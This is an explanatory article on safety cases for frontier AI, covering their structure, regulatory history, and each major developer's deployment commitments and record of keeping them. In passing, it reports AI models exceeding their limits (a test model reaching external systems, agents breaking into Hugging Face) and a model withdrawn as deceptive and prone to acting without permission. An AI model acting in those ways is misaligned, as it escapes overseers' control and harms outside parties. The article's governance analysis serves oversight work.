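# Commitments by AI developers to base deployment decisions on safety cases

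## What a safety case is and what developers were asked to do with it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use under stated conditions. Companies that run nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and other hazardous systems write safety cases before major decisions, such as whether to build or operate an installation. A regulator often has to accept the case before work can proceed. In October 2024, five researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, proposed that companies building the most capable AI systems write safety cases too.

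*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) makes six recommendations to frontier developers, the organisations that design and train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The term excludes companies that only build products on someone else's model. The paper is concerned with catastrophic harms, on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It starts from the premise that if such harms are possible, a developer should be able to explain why it thinks a system is safe enough to deploy, in a form that other people can check.

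### The four parts

Every safety case has an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope.

The objective of a safety case is what the developer has to show, such as that releasing a model poses no unacceptable risk. The top claim states this objective at the head of the case. Buhl and colleagues require the top claim to concern an outcome. A reader could accept that the developer's staff tested a model with the best available techniques (a fact about procedure) and that the model's design meets a published standard (a fact about the product), and still doubt that the system is safe enough.

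The argument connects the top claim to the evidence. The developer breaks the top claim into smaller claims that together imply it, and explains why the evidence gives good reason to believe each one. A reviewer therefore has to check separately whether the smaller claims imply the top claim and whether the evidence supports each of them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published template for a safety case about cyberattacks because it omits the explanation. The template places evidence directly beneath the claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks, without explaining why the evidence establishes that claim.

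Developers can choose among several kinds of argument. In an inability argument, the developer contends that the system lacks the dangerous capability, while in a safeguards argument, the developer concedes that the system has it but contends that safeguards prevent the harm. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to rely on inability arguments and later ones to need other arguments, because a model that keeps improving will eventually gain the dangerous capability.

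The evidence in a safety case consists of observable facts, such as test results, reports from people hired to attack the system, the judgements of outside experts, and records of company procedures. It rarely proves a claim. Safety engineers use the word "defeater" for a fact or doubt that, if true, breaks a step in the argument, and a good reviewer spends much of the time looking for defeaters. For example, if a test failed to draw out a model's full ability, a low score is only weak evidence that the model lacks that ability.

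The scope of a safety case sets the conditions under which it holds, including the model version, the safeguards, who can use the system and how, and the period for which the developer vouches for the argument. The developer should also list which later changes the case allows for and which would require a new one. Scope is harder to define for AI than for a chemical plant because frontier developers have so far released general-purpose systems to very large numbers of people, and the "stated use" is often close to anything a user might think of. Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers may eventually have to write cases for particular applications instead of general release.

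The reviewer reads all four parts presuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. Suppose a developer runs a handful of tests for dangerous biological knowledge and finds nothing alarming. That result would be enough if the reviewer presumed the system safe. Because the reviewer presumes it unsafe, the developer must also show that the tests would have found the knowledge if the model had it.

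### A sketch of a case for a current model

Buhl and colleagues sketch what an early safety case for a frontier system might contain. Their hypothetical system is a neural network with one trillion parameters, trained with 10²⁶ computing operations on text from the web and then tuned on human feedback. Anyone with a free online account can use it through an interface on the developer's servers, but the developer does not release the weights (the trained parameters). An AI assistant monitors activity and flags suspected violations of the usage policy to a member of staff.

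The sketch has a numerical objective. Risk is unacceptable if the probability of an event with at least 1,000 deaths is 10⁻⁷ a year or more. Writing D for the number of deaths in an event that the system causes, the developer must show that

P(an event with D ≥ 1,000 in a given year) < 10⁻⁷

or less than one chance in ten million each year. At exactly that rate one such event would happen on average every ten million years.

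The developer makes an inability argument, contending that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. It supports this with a set of capability red lines, which are levels of dangerous ability the system must not reach, and presents evidence that the system falls short of each one. The evidence includes a report on how the company identified the risks, the results of an expert consultation that set the red lines, an evaluation report with the script that ran the tests, a report from external testers, and an analysis that extrapolates how much the model's abilities might grow after release.

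The last item matters because the sketch's assumptions expire. A released model becomes more capable as users find better prompts and programmers build scaffolding, the surrounding software that lets a model use tools or work through long tasks. The developer therefore leaves enough room between the model's measured abilities and the red lines to absorb a year of expected gains from prompting and scaffolding, with a further allowance for extra training set at 10 percent of the original training compute, here 10²⁵ operations. Once these buffers are used up, the case lapses and the developer has to write a new one.

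The sketch depends most on two assumptions. The first is that the red lines are complete. If the experts drew lines for biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the model contributed to a disaster by a route that nobody had listed, every smaller claim in the case would be true and the top claim false. The risk identification report is meant to prevent this, so the case depends on that report being thorough. The second is that a model "below every red line" poses a risk of "less than one in ten million a year". No item on the evidence list measures a probability that small, so the figure has to come from expert judgement about what a model below the lines could do in the hands of all its users. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that a case like this would be sound, even for near-term systems, and they expect early cases to use looser objectives, either qualitative ones or capability thresholds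 that stand in for risk.

### System cards, test reports and safety frameworks

Frontier developers already publish a good deal about safety, and it is easy to take one of the existing documents for a safety case.

| Document | What it covers | What the developer sets out in it |
|---|---|---|
| Test report | One set of tests on one model | Methods and results |
| System card | One model, at release | The tests the developer ran and the safeguards it applied |
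| Safety framework | All of a company's frontier models | Rules for assessing severe risks, and the safeguards that each level of danger demands |
| Safety case | One system in one operational context | Why the evidence shows that the risk is acceptable |

A test report supplies only evidence, while a system card comes closer to a safety case. Buhl and colleagues think developers arguably already make inability arguments in their system cards, and Feakins and colleagues likewise see in them an implicit account of risks and how the developer reduced them. But the reader has to reconstruct the argument. A developer might report in a system card that a model scored below trained biologists on a laboratory test, and leave the reader to infer that such a model could not give a novice dangerous help. In a safety case, the developer would have to state and defend that inference, and a biologist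 who disagreed could challenge it directly.

Whereas a safety case covers a particular system, a safety framework is a policy for a whole company. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, traces the idea to METR's own 2023 proposal and dates the first pilot to September of that year. Most frameworks name capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. A company may have more than one framework. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and kept its Preparedness Framework as the basis for managing the most serious risks. The newer framework sets out processes for models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, models it uses internally.

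The difference is clearest when a developer follows its framework perfectly. Suppose the framework requires stronger safeguards once a model can give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Staff run the tests that the framework prescribes, the model scores below the threshold, and the company releases it with ordinary safeguards. An auditor could confirm every step without learning why the threshold sits where it does, or why a model just below it poses acceptable risk when anyone with a free account can use it. Buhl and colleagues hold that a safety case must also justify the framework itself, by explaining why a company that follows it avoids unacceptable risk.

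Frameworks do need that scrutiny. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it was tightening controls across its research systems after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cyber testing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company also began rewriting its safety rules, which it conceded were out of date. Proof that staff had followed the old rules would have shown only compliance with rules the company no longer thought adequate.

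A developer can still base the central argument of its safety case on the thresholds in its framework, or on the safeguards it commits to there. It can also use the safety case to defend the parts of the framework that call for judgement, such as a rule that safeguards must be "sufficient".

### Where the practice came from

The British nuclear industry was the first to use safety cases. Feakins and colleagues date their formal introduction to 1965, the year of the Nuclear Installations Act. Under the Act every nuclear plant needs a licence, and a standard licence condition requires the operator to produce and maintain an adequate safety case (Wilkinson 2002, *Safety Cases*). After the 1974 explosion at Flixborough, which killed 28 people, and the 1976 Seveso disaster in Italy, British regulations of 1984 required chemical manufacturers to write safety reports on their major hazards. The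 Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea was destroyed on 6 July 1988, and 167 people died. The first of the public inquiry's 106 recommendations was that operators submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). The offshore safety case regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). In 1996 the Ministry of Defence made safety cases an essential part of buying safety-related equipment (Sujan, Habli and colleagues 2016, *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*), and the practice also spread to railways, civil aviation and, more recently, cars.

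This spread reflected a change in how regulators write rules. Wilkinson contrasts two British laws on factory machinery. Under the power press regulations of 1965, nobody could use a press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device. The Factories Act of 1961 required only that dangerous machine parts be "securely fenced" and left the method to the factory. Detailed rules are easy to check, but they become outdated, and a company can satisfy all of them without thinking through what might go wrong in its own plant. Under a goal-setting rule, the company has to show how it met the goal, which it does in a safety case. Buhl and colleagues see the same situation in AI, where the technology changes too fast for anyone to write lasting rules and developers know more than any government about their own systems.

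The analogy has a gap, though, that affects how much an AI developer's promise is worth. In the regimes Wilkinson describes, a competent and independent regulator challenges the case and can prohibit the activity if the case has serious shortcomings. Once the regulator accepts the case, the operator commits an offence by departing from it. Buhl and colleagues discuss such regulation, but under the six recommendations, developers would produce safety cases without it.

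Feakins and colleagues emphasize a second difference. In established industries, engineers begin a safety case at the design stage and update it until the system is retired, whereas most writing on AI safety cases concerns the moment of deployment. They give the example of aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers made a long series of careful decisions, with testing as only one step. If AI companies keep the name but drop the method, they argue, the success of safety cases in other industries (itself disputed) is no longer a reason to use them for AI. This objection is serious for most of the literature they survey. It applies less to Buhl and colleagues, who do ask developers to start early and keep updating, though only briefly and without much detail on how the safety case should account for decisions made during training.

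### Who writes, who reviews, who decides

Buhl and colleagues divide the use of a safety case into three steps, which different people should carry out. The developer writes the case. A reviewer inside or outside the company then assesses it. Finally, the case and the review go to the people with authority over the decision, perhaps senior management, the board or a regulator. Sometimes one body does two of these jobs. A nuclear regulator, for example, both reviews the case and decides whether to permit the activity. For a company regulating itself, they propose that a dedicated team write the case, a separate internal team evaluate and approve it, and the company's leadership decide.

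The timing of a safety case matters as much as the division of labour, because a case completed after a decision can only justify that decision. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation advises its inspectors in *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) that a project should have a satisfactory case before certain stages begin, including construction, commissioning and operation.

The six recommendations to developers follow from this sequence:

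- Write safety cases for the next generation of frontier systems. The first ones can simply spell out the arguments that readers now have to infer from model cards and frameworks.
- Commit not to deploy future generations until a safety case has passed internal review.
- Build the capacity to write and review cases inside the company, by assigning responsibilities, hiring people with the right expertise and setting up procedures for keeping records.
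- Start the case when planning a training run, and go on updating it after deployment, both at intervals and when something happens, such as the discovery of a new way round the safeguards.
- Share cases with outsiders, above all governments, and consider giving versions (with sensitive material removed if need be) to outside researchers, companies that build on the model, and the public.
- Take part in industry-wide work on methods and good practice.

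Five of these involve more work or more openness from developers. Only the commitment on deployment could stop a company from releasing a product. Buhl and colleagues define deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks, which includes use by the developer's own staff. The condition is internal review by company staff who did not write the case. Buhl and colleagues would also like outside experts to take part, but regard that as a goal for a mature system and not a reason to wait. The commitment applies to "future generations", so for the next generation a developer could meet the recommendations by writing a case that does not bind its deployment decision. However, Buhl and colleagues suggest that companies consider making the commitment at once, because the abilities of the next systems are so uncertain.

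They also advise decision-makers not to rely on safety cases until the methods are more robust. This is compatible with the recommendation if a safety case is necessary but not sufficient for release. A company can refuse to deploy a model without an adequate case and still treat a passing case as one input among several. Buhl and colleagues conclude that if nobody yet knows how to write an adequate case for a sufficiently advanced model, the developer should not deploy it.

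A developer might hold back a safe model because it could not explain in writing why the model is safe. Buhl and colleagues accept that this could happen in theory but find it hard to imagine in practice. That seems too dismissive, because they also expect experts to disagree about what makes a safety case adequate, and a review team could reject a safe model because its members cannot agree on what would show that it is safe. Approving an unsafe model is at least as likely, since reviewers who are colleagues of the people who built it have reasons to accept a weak argument, and the recommendation does not specify how strong the argument must be.

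## What makes a statement a commitment, and what each developer has promised

A developer that accepts the recommendation on deployment has to turn it into a promise, and how much the promise is worth depends on its wording. The simplest version would be "We will not deploy a new frontier model until its safety case has passed internal review." This binds the developer, applies whenever it plans to deploy a new frontier model, requires it to produce a safety case, and rules out deployment if the case fails. It does not specify what standard the case must meet, which exceptions apply, or who can check that the developer kept its word.

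A developer can use any of these seven parts to get out of its promise. If it has promised a safety case for every "significantly more capable" model, its managers can decide that the next model is only a little more capable. If it has promised a "strong" argument, they can decide that a weak one is strong. If nobody can describe an event that would show the developer had broken its promise, it has not made a commitment, however sincere its managers are.

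### From aspiration to binding rule

An aspiration is not a commitment, because a company can hold one for years without acting on it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls safety cases "an aspirational north star", and nothing OpenAI does could break that statement.

A recommendation binds nobody, including the company that makes it. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), contains a table of measures that Anthropic thinks the whole industry should take, but the company says it cannot commit to taking them unilaterally.

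When a company sets a public goal, it names a result and often a date. Anthropic publishes such goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It describes them as goals, not hard commitments, and promises to grade its own progress openly. Missing one causes the company some embarrassment.

A company makes a promise by stating what it will do if some condition holds. Promises that depend on what rivals do are weaker than promises that depend only on the company's own models, because the company may never have to keep them. A company can also rewrite any promise it made voluntarily, unless a contract or law prevents it. Even then, the company may control what it is bound to do. California's SB 53, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to comply with a framework they write themselves.

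### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to AGORA's copy, each company would publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which risks become intolerable, explain how they were chosen, and describe what the company would do if a model reached them. "In the extreme", the companies commit not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.

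This last clause covers development as well as deployment, and it makes no exception for what rivals might do. But the standard is much weaker, because each company sets its own thresholds, takes advice from governments "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether the remaining risk is below them. The companies can also change their approach if they publish the change and their reasons. They promised to be open with the public unless that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in their assessments.

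A company could meet the Seoul commitments in full without arguing that a model below its thresholds is safe enough, so the commitments are not a promise to produce safety cases.

### Anthropic

Anthropic had made a similar promise eight months earlier, in the first version of its policy. According to GovAI's analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required, which it called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still summarised the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

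Version 2.0, of October 2024, brought the policy closer to the idea of a safety case. Anthropic had previously specified its tests in advance, but now its staff had to make an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. Safety case methods also inspired its new process for judging safeguards. At the same time, Anthropic dropped or loosened several rules that outsiders could have checked. It no longer promised to use 1 percent of compute on drawing out a model's abilities or to build a sixfold buffer into its tests, and it extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. Anthropic explains that detailed methods go out of date as research advances and that nobody can yet calculate the right buffer. These reasons are fair, but an argument is harder to audit than a number. The new policy therefore required more of the staff who wrote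 the case and gave outsiders fewer specific commitments to hold the company to.

The policy also came to require an affirmative case about the model's own behaviour. If a model could fully automate entry-level AI research, Anthropic had to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels, a clause that *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025) quotes. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this threshold, but that the threshold was increasingly difficult to rule out and its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised when it launched Claude Opus 4.5.

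Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0 and removed the pledge to pause. It justified the change by citing a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The company conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

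Anthropic now separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the industry should do, and most of the language that resembles a safety case is in its recommendations for the industry. These say that a developer whose models could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons "should make a strong argument" that users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself commits to maintaining or improving its existing protections against such weapons. It also expects to meet the standard it recommends for the industry but does not guarantee that it will.

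The company still promises to delay models in two situations, and both depend on its competitors:

- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
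- Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic will then match or exceed their safety measures, and delay until it does.

A model counts as "highly capable" here only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that probably include the automation of research. In version 3.4 (July 2026), Anthropic clarified that the second condition is not met when AI tools speed up research but overall progress stays constant or slows. Neither promise would therefore apply to a model that was dangerous in biology but could not automate research. Anthropic does say that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

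Anthropic's main written product is now the Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Anthropic uses the report to assess the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that competitors' models pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission, must approve it too. A Risk Report contains much of what a safety case would, but outside the two situations above, Anthropic has not promised to withhold a model when the report's argument is weak.

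The rewrite angered people who had trusted the old pledge. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. In a LessWrong discussion titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalled that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy as an explicit commitment and urged him to hold the company to it. Anthropic replies that it always intended the policy to be a living document. Both accounts can be true. Even if a company reserves the right to rewrite its policy, and so does not violate the policy by rewriting it, its staff may have led others to expect that it would keep the central promise.

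### OpenAI

OpenAI's main promises are in its Preparedness Framework, rewritten in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two capability thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment. A model with Critical capability could open up new routes, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development as well. Staff write a Capabilities Report on whether the model has crossed a threshold and a Safeguards Report on how the safeguards work and how effective they are. Together, the reports address the same questions as an inability argument and a safeguards argument. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal safety leaders, reviews both reports and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

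OpenAI's policy allows it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that the risk landscape has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Unlike Anthropic's two promises to delay, OpenAI's promise therefore still applies when the company knows little about its rivals.

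OpenAI moved towards safety cases after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. In a September post, it said that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues, and that it was working on a framework to codify the practice. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* notes that the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment.

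Seven weeks later, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. This is much firmer than an aspiration, but it describes current practice, which OpenAI can change without breaking a promise. OpenAI also wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas its April 2025 framework made that group's review a regular step before deployment.

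On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits for the whole industry. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. OpenAI's leaders also asked rivals to join them in committing never to build superintelligence in a way that surrenders humanity's control over its future. Nobody could tell whether a company had broken that commitment unless developers first agreed on what surrendering control means. The proposed first threshold, whether a developer can reliably monitor its model, would be easier to test. OpenAI suggests that developers compare models partly by perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text.

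### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Google DeepMind's promise is the closest to the one Buhl and colleagues recommend. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. The company promises to make a model that has reached such a level generally available only after a corporate governance body finds its safety case adequate. Version 3.0, released in September 2025, extended safety case review to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach the levels for machine learning research. The framework also sets earlier alert thresholds. When a model reaches one, bodies such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan, according to the text reproduced in *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*. The promise specifies when a safety case is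 required and what depends on it, but Google decides what counts as adequate.

METR quotes the frameworks of the other four companies in the December 2025 edition of its survey. Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. But it defines its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which on a natural reading excludes a model that only matches what a competitor's model already makes possible. Microsoft rates each tracked capability as low, medium, high or critical, and uses the rating to inform its decisions on mitigation and deployment. Amazon promises to apply "appropriate safeguards" once tests show that a model has crossed a critical threshold. xAI lists numerical thresholds, which should be the easiest kind to check, but introduces them as measures that it "may utilize".

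| Developer and policy | Trigger | What the developer must produce or do | Consequence if it falls short | Main way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories (2024) | Risk reaches the company's own thresholds | Publish a framework and keep risk below the thresholds | No development or deployment, "in the extreme" | The company sets the thresholds and assesses the risk |
| Google DeepMind (version 3.0, 2025) | Model reaches a Critical Capability Level | Safety case | No general release | The company decides what is adequate |
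| Anthropic (version 3.4, 2026) | Every three to six months, or a significantly more capable model | Risk Report, or analysis of the single model | Delay, in two situations that depend on rivals | Competitors behave otherwise, or the model is not "highly capable" |
| OpenAI (Preparedness Framework, 2025) | Model reaches High or Critical capability | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report | No deployment; at Critical, safeguards during development too | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
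| Meta (cited by METR, 2025) | Model reaches the critical risk threshold | Mitigate the risk | Stop development | Threat is not one the model "uniquely" enables |
| Microsoft (cited by METR, 2025) | Tests indicate a tracked capability | Risk rating from low to critical | Halt deployment or development | Qualitative thresholds |
| Amazon (cited by METR, 2025) | Tests show a critical threshold crossed | "Appropriate safeguards" | Halt deployment | The company decides what is appropriate |
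| xAI (cited by METR, 2025) | Model exceeds a numerical threshold | Tests against set measures | Halt deployment | xAI "may" use the thresholds |

### Hard cases

A launch date puts pressure on any of these promises. A company that sets the date first and writes the safety case afterwards still keeps a promise not to deploy before the case has passed review, provided the review ends in time. But the promise affects the deployment decision only if the reviewers can delay the launch. In OpenAI's favour, it cancelled the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* relays the explanation from OpenAI's head of safety systems that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to act without the user's permission. However, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports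 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, which the company's head of preparedness defended as a good balance that automation had made possible. A developer could remove much of the doubt by promising a minimum period for review, and by starting the safety case when it plans the training run, as Buhl and colleagues advise.

A company may also change its rules shortly before a launch. On 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 standard, it narrowed the security part of that standard. The earlier version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers Anthropic promised to protect its models against, while the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, and that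 this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. This reasoning is plausible, but a company that had failed to meet its own standard would have published the same amendment as an honest company correcting a mistake. Under version 3.4, Anthropic can still publish a new policy on the day it takes effect. Outsiders could more easily tell a correction from a failure to comply if a company promised to apply weaker rules only to models whose training began after the change.

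It can be unclear when a series of minor updates adds up to a new system. In version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic said it would reassess a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) or after six months of accumulated improvements. Since version 3.0, it has promised a separate analysis of a public model only when it judges the model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. A system card can count as a public analysis, so each release with a thorough system card can raise the baseline for the next. A long run of modest updates might therefore never trigger the separate analysis, although Anthropic would cover the models in its next periodic report. The buffers in Buhl and colleagues' sketch handle this better, because the developer fixes in advance how much improvement the safety case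 allows for.

The promises cover models that a company uses only internally less consistently. Buhl and colleagues count use by the developer's staff as deployment, but they add in a footnote that they mainly had internal deployment in mind. They almost certainly meant external deployment, since they then mention internal deployment as a further use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers only some internal models, and only for the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Anthropic includes an internal model in its Risk Reports if the model could pose misalignment or research risks significantly greater than those of earlier models. It has 30 days after reaching that conclusion to publish an analysis, so staff may already be using the model by then. Under the Seoul commitments, companies must also assess risks during development, but they decide how.

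This gap matters more than it did when Buhl and colleagues wrote. The model that reached Hugging Face's systems had not been released to the public, and Anthropic identifies AI systems used heavily inside AI companies as the most likely near-term source of serious sabotage in its policy. OpenAI's November 2026 requirement of a safety review before internal deployment is the most direct response. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

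### Loose commitments or firm ones

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who has written on such policies for the Carnegie Endowment, favours starting early with loose commitments and improving them with use. The first years of Anthropic's policy partly support this approach. Within a year, the company found that several of its detailed rules were hard to apply or relied on measurements that nobody could make. It would probably have written nothing if it had waited until it had a precise and permanent rule. Anthropic also says the policy worked as a "forcing function" that made different parts of the company cooperate on safeguards they would otherwise have postponed. Other developers followed, and METR counted twelve companies with published policies by December 2025. GovAI says these frameworks laid a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

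Critics of loose commitments can point to the same history. A commitment does not necessarily improve with use, and a company may discover how burdensome a promise is at about the time it starts to apply. Two weeks after admitting that it could no longer easily rule out one of its thresholds, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause. The timing does not prove that one caused the other, and Anthropic gave a different reason, but a sceptic in 2023 would have predicted this pattern. Participants on LessWrong also disputed Karnofsky's consistency. One praised his public comments as clear and consistent over time, and another disagreed, citing his earlier report *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*.

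Much of this disagreement goes away if a company separates what a commitment requires from how firmly it binds. Karnofsky is right that the tests, thresholds and standards of argument have to change as the science does. But a company can firmly commit from the start to write a case before release, have named people review it, and hold the model back if they reject it, because these duties do not depend on any scientific result. Buhl and colleagues' recommendation on deployment has this form. Anthropic's objection still applies to the duty to hold back, because a company that expects to abandon a promise under pressure from rivals is more honest if it says so in advance. However, Anthropic could have kept the pledge with a stated exception, as OpenAI did in 2025, and the public would then have had an announcement to scrutinise whenever the company used the exception.

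A company may also pause without having promised to. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026. In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and put off early training of its next model until January, a delay of six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay proactive and not a response to any particular danger. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's latest measures as first steps "which we hope to formalize over time". These pauses cost money and deserve credit. But Anthropic chose the length of its delay and could have ended it at any time. If it had decided not to delay at all, nobody outside the company would have had a promise to cite.

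### How well developers have kept their word

The Seoul commitments set a task with a deadline, the summit in France, so it is simple to check whether companies have done it. METR's December 2025 list of companies with frontier safety policies, which came some ten months after that summit, includes ten of the sixteen original signatories. It omits IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. METR decides what counts as a policy, so some of these six may have published documents that it left out.

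Fewer companies matched the strongest clause, which rules out developing or deploying a model whose risks they cannot contain. METR checked separately for conditions for halting deployment and for halting development, and only six of the sixteen companies had both: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions for halting deployment only, and Cohere had neither. METR recorded only whether a policy contained such conditions, not how strong they were. It also used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from before the company removed its general pledge.

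Anthropic has published the most detailed account of its own lapses of any developer. After the first year of its policy, it reported four. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and it had replaced placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests without updating the policy. Some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as step-by-step reasoning or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer it had promised. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, but it reviewed itself, so the list includes only what it was willing to find and disclose. The missing techniques are the most serious lapse, since they could lead a company to underestimate what its model can do. For the late evaluations and the missing buffer, Anthropic changed its policy as well as its practice,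 lengthening the interval between evaluations and dropping the numerical buffer requirement.

Anthropic's record on dated goals looks better. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that on 6 October 2026 the company met a goal due on 1 January 2027. It had promised to build an internal method for finding ways round its biological and chemical weapons safeguards that would match the combined findings of outside participants in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic compared its automated system with bounties it ran from 20 April to 11 September. It wrote the goal, chose the comparison and judged the result, but it had set the measure of success beforehand, which makes the claim easier to examine than most.

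The clearest recent gap between a promise and its fulfilment concerns outside evaluators. On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic had pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's promise of "deep access", under which evaluators receive some of the internal resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation requires. Apollo will send six people for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that access to some resources for a limited project falls short of access like an employee's. He also points out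 that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a voluntary accord with the White House and did not mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI describes this as a first phase with longer engagements to follow, so it may yet meet the pledge. But Altman gave no date and did not define the access he meant, so OpenAI can keep reporting progress without ever clearly breaking the pledge.

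## Producing a safety case and what developers have published so far

Before writing a safety case, a developer has to decide what kind of argument to make. This choice depends mostly on what its model can do, and it determines which tests staff must run and where a reviewer will look for defeaters.

### The kinds of argument

An inability argument requires evidence that the model fails at the dangerous task and that the tests would have revealed the ability if the model had it. Developers can't let a model attempt a real attack, so they test it on proxy tasks, safer exercises that require the same skills. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes this method for misuse. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes inability as the simplest and best understood argument. If a model cannot do something dangerous,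 its developer doesn't need to show that its filters work or that the model would not try to cause harm.

To make a safeguards argument, the developer has to show how much its safeguards slow an attacker down, how quickly staff would notice a successful attack, and that it will keep the safeguards running. Much of this evidence concerns outside attackers, whose skill and patience the developer can only estimate.

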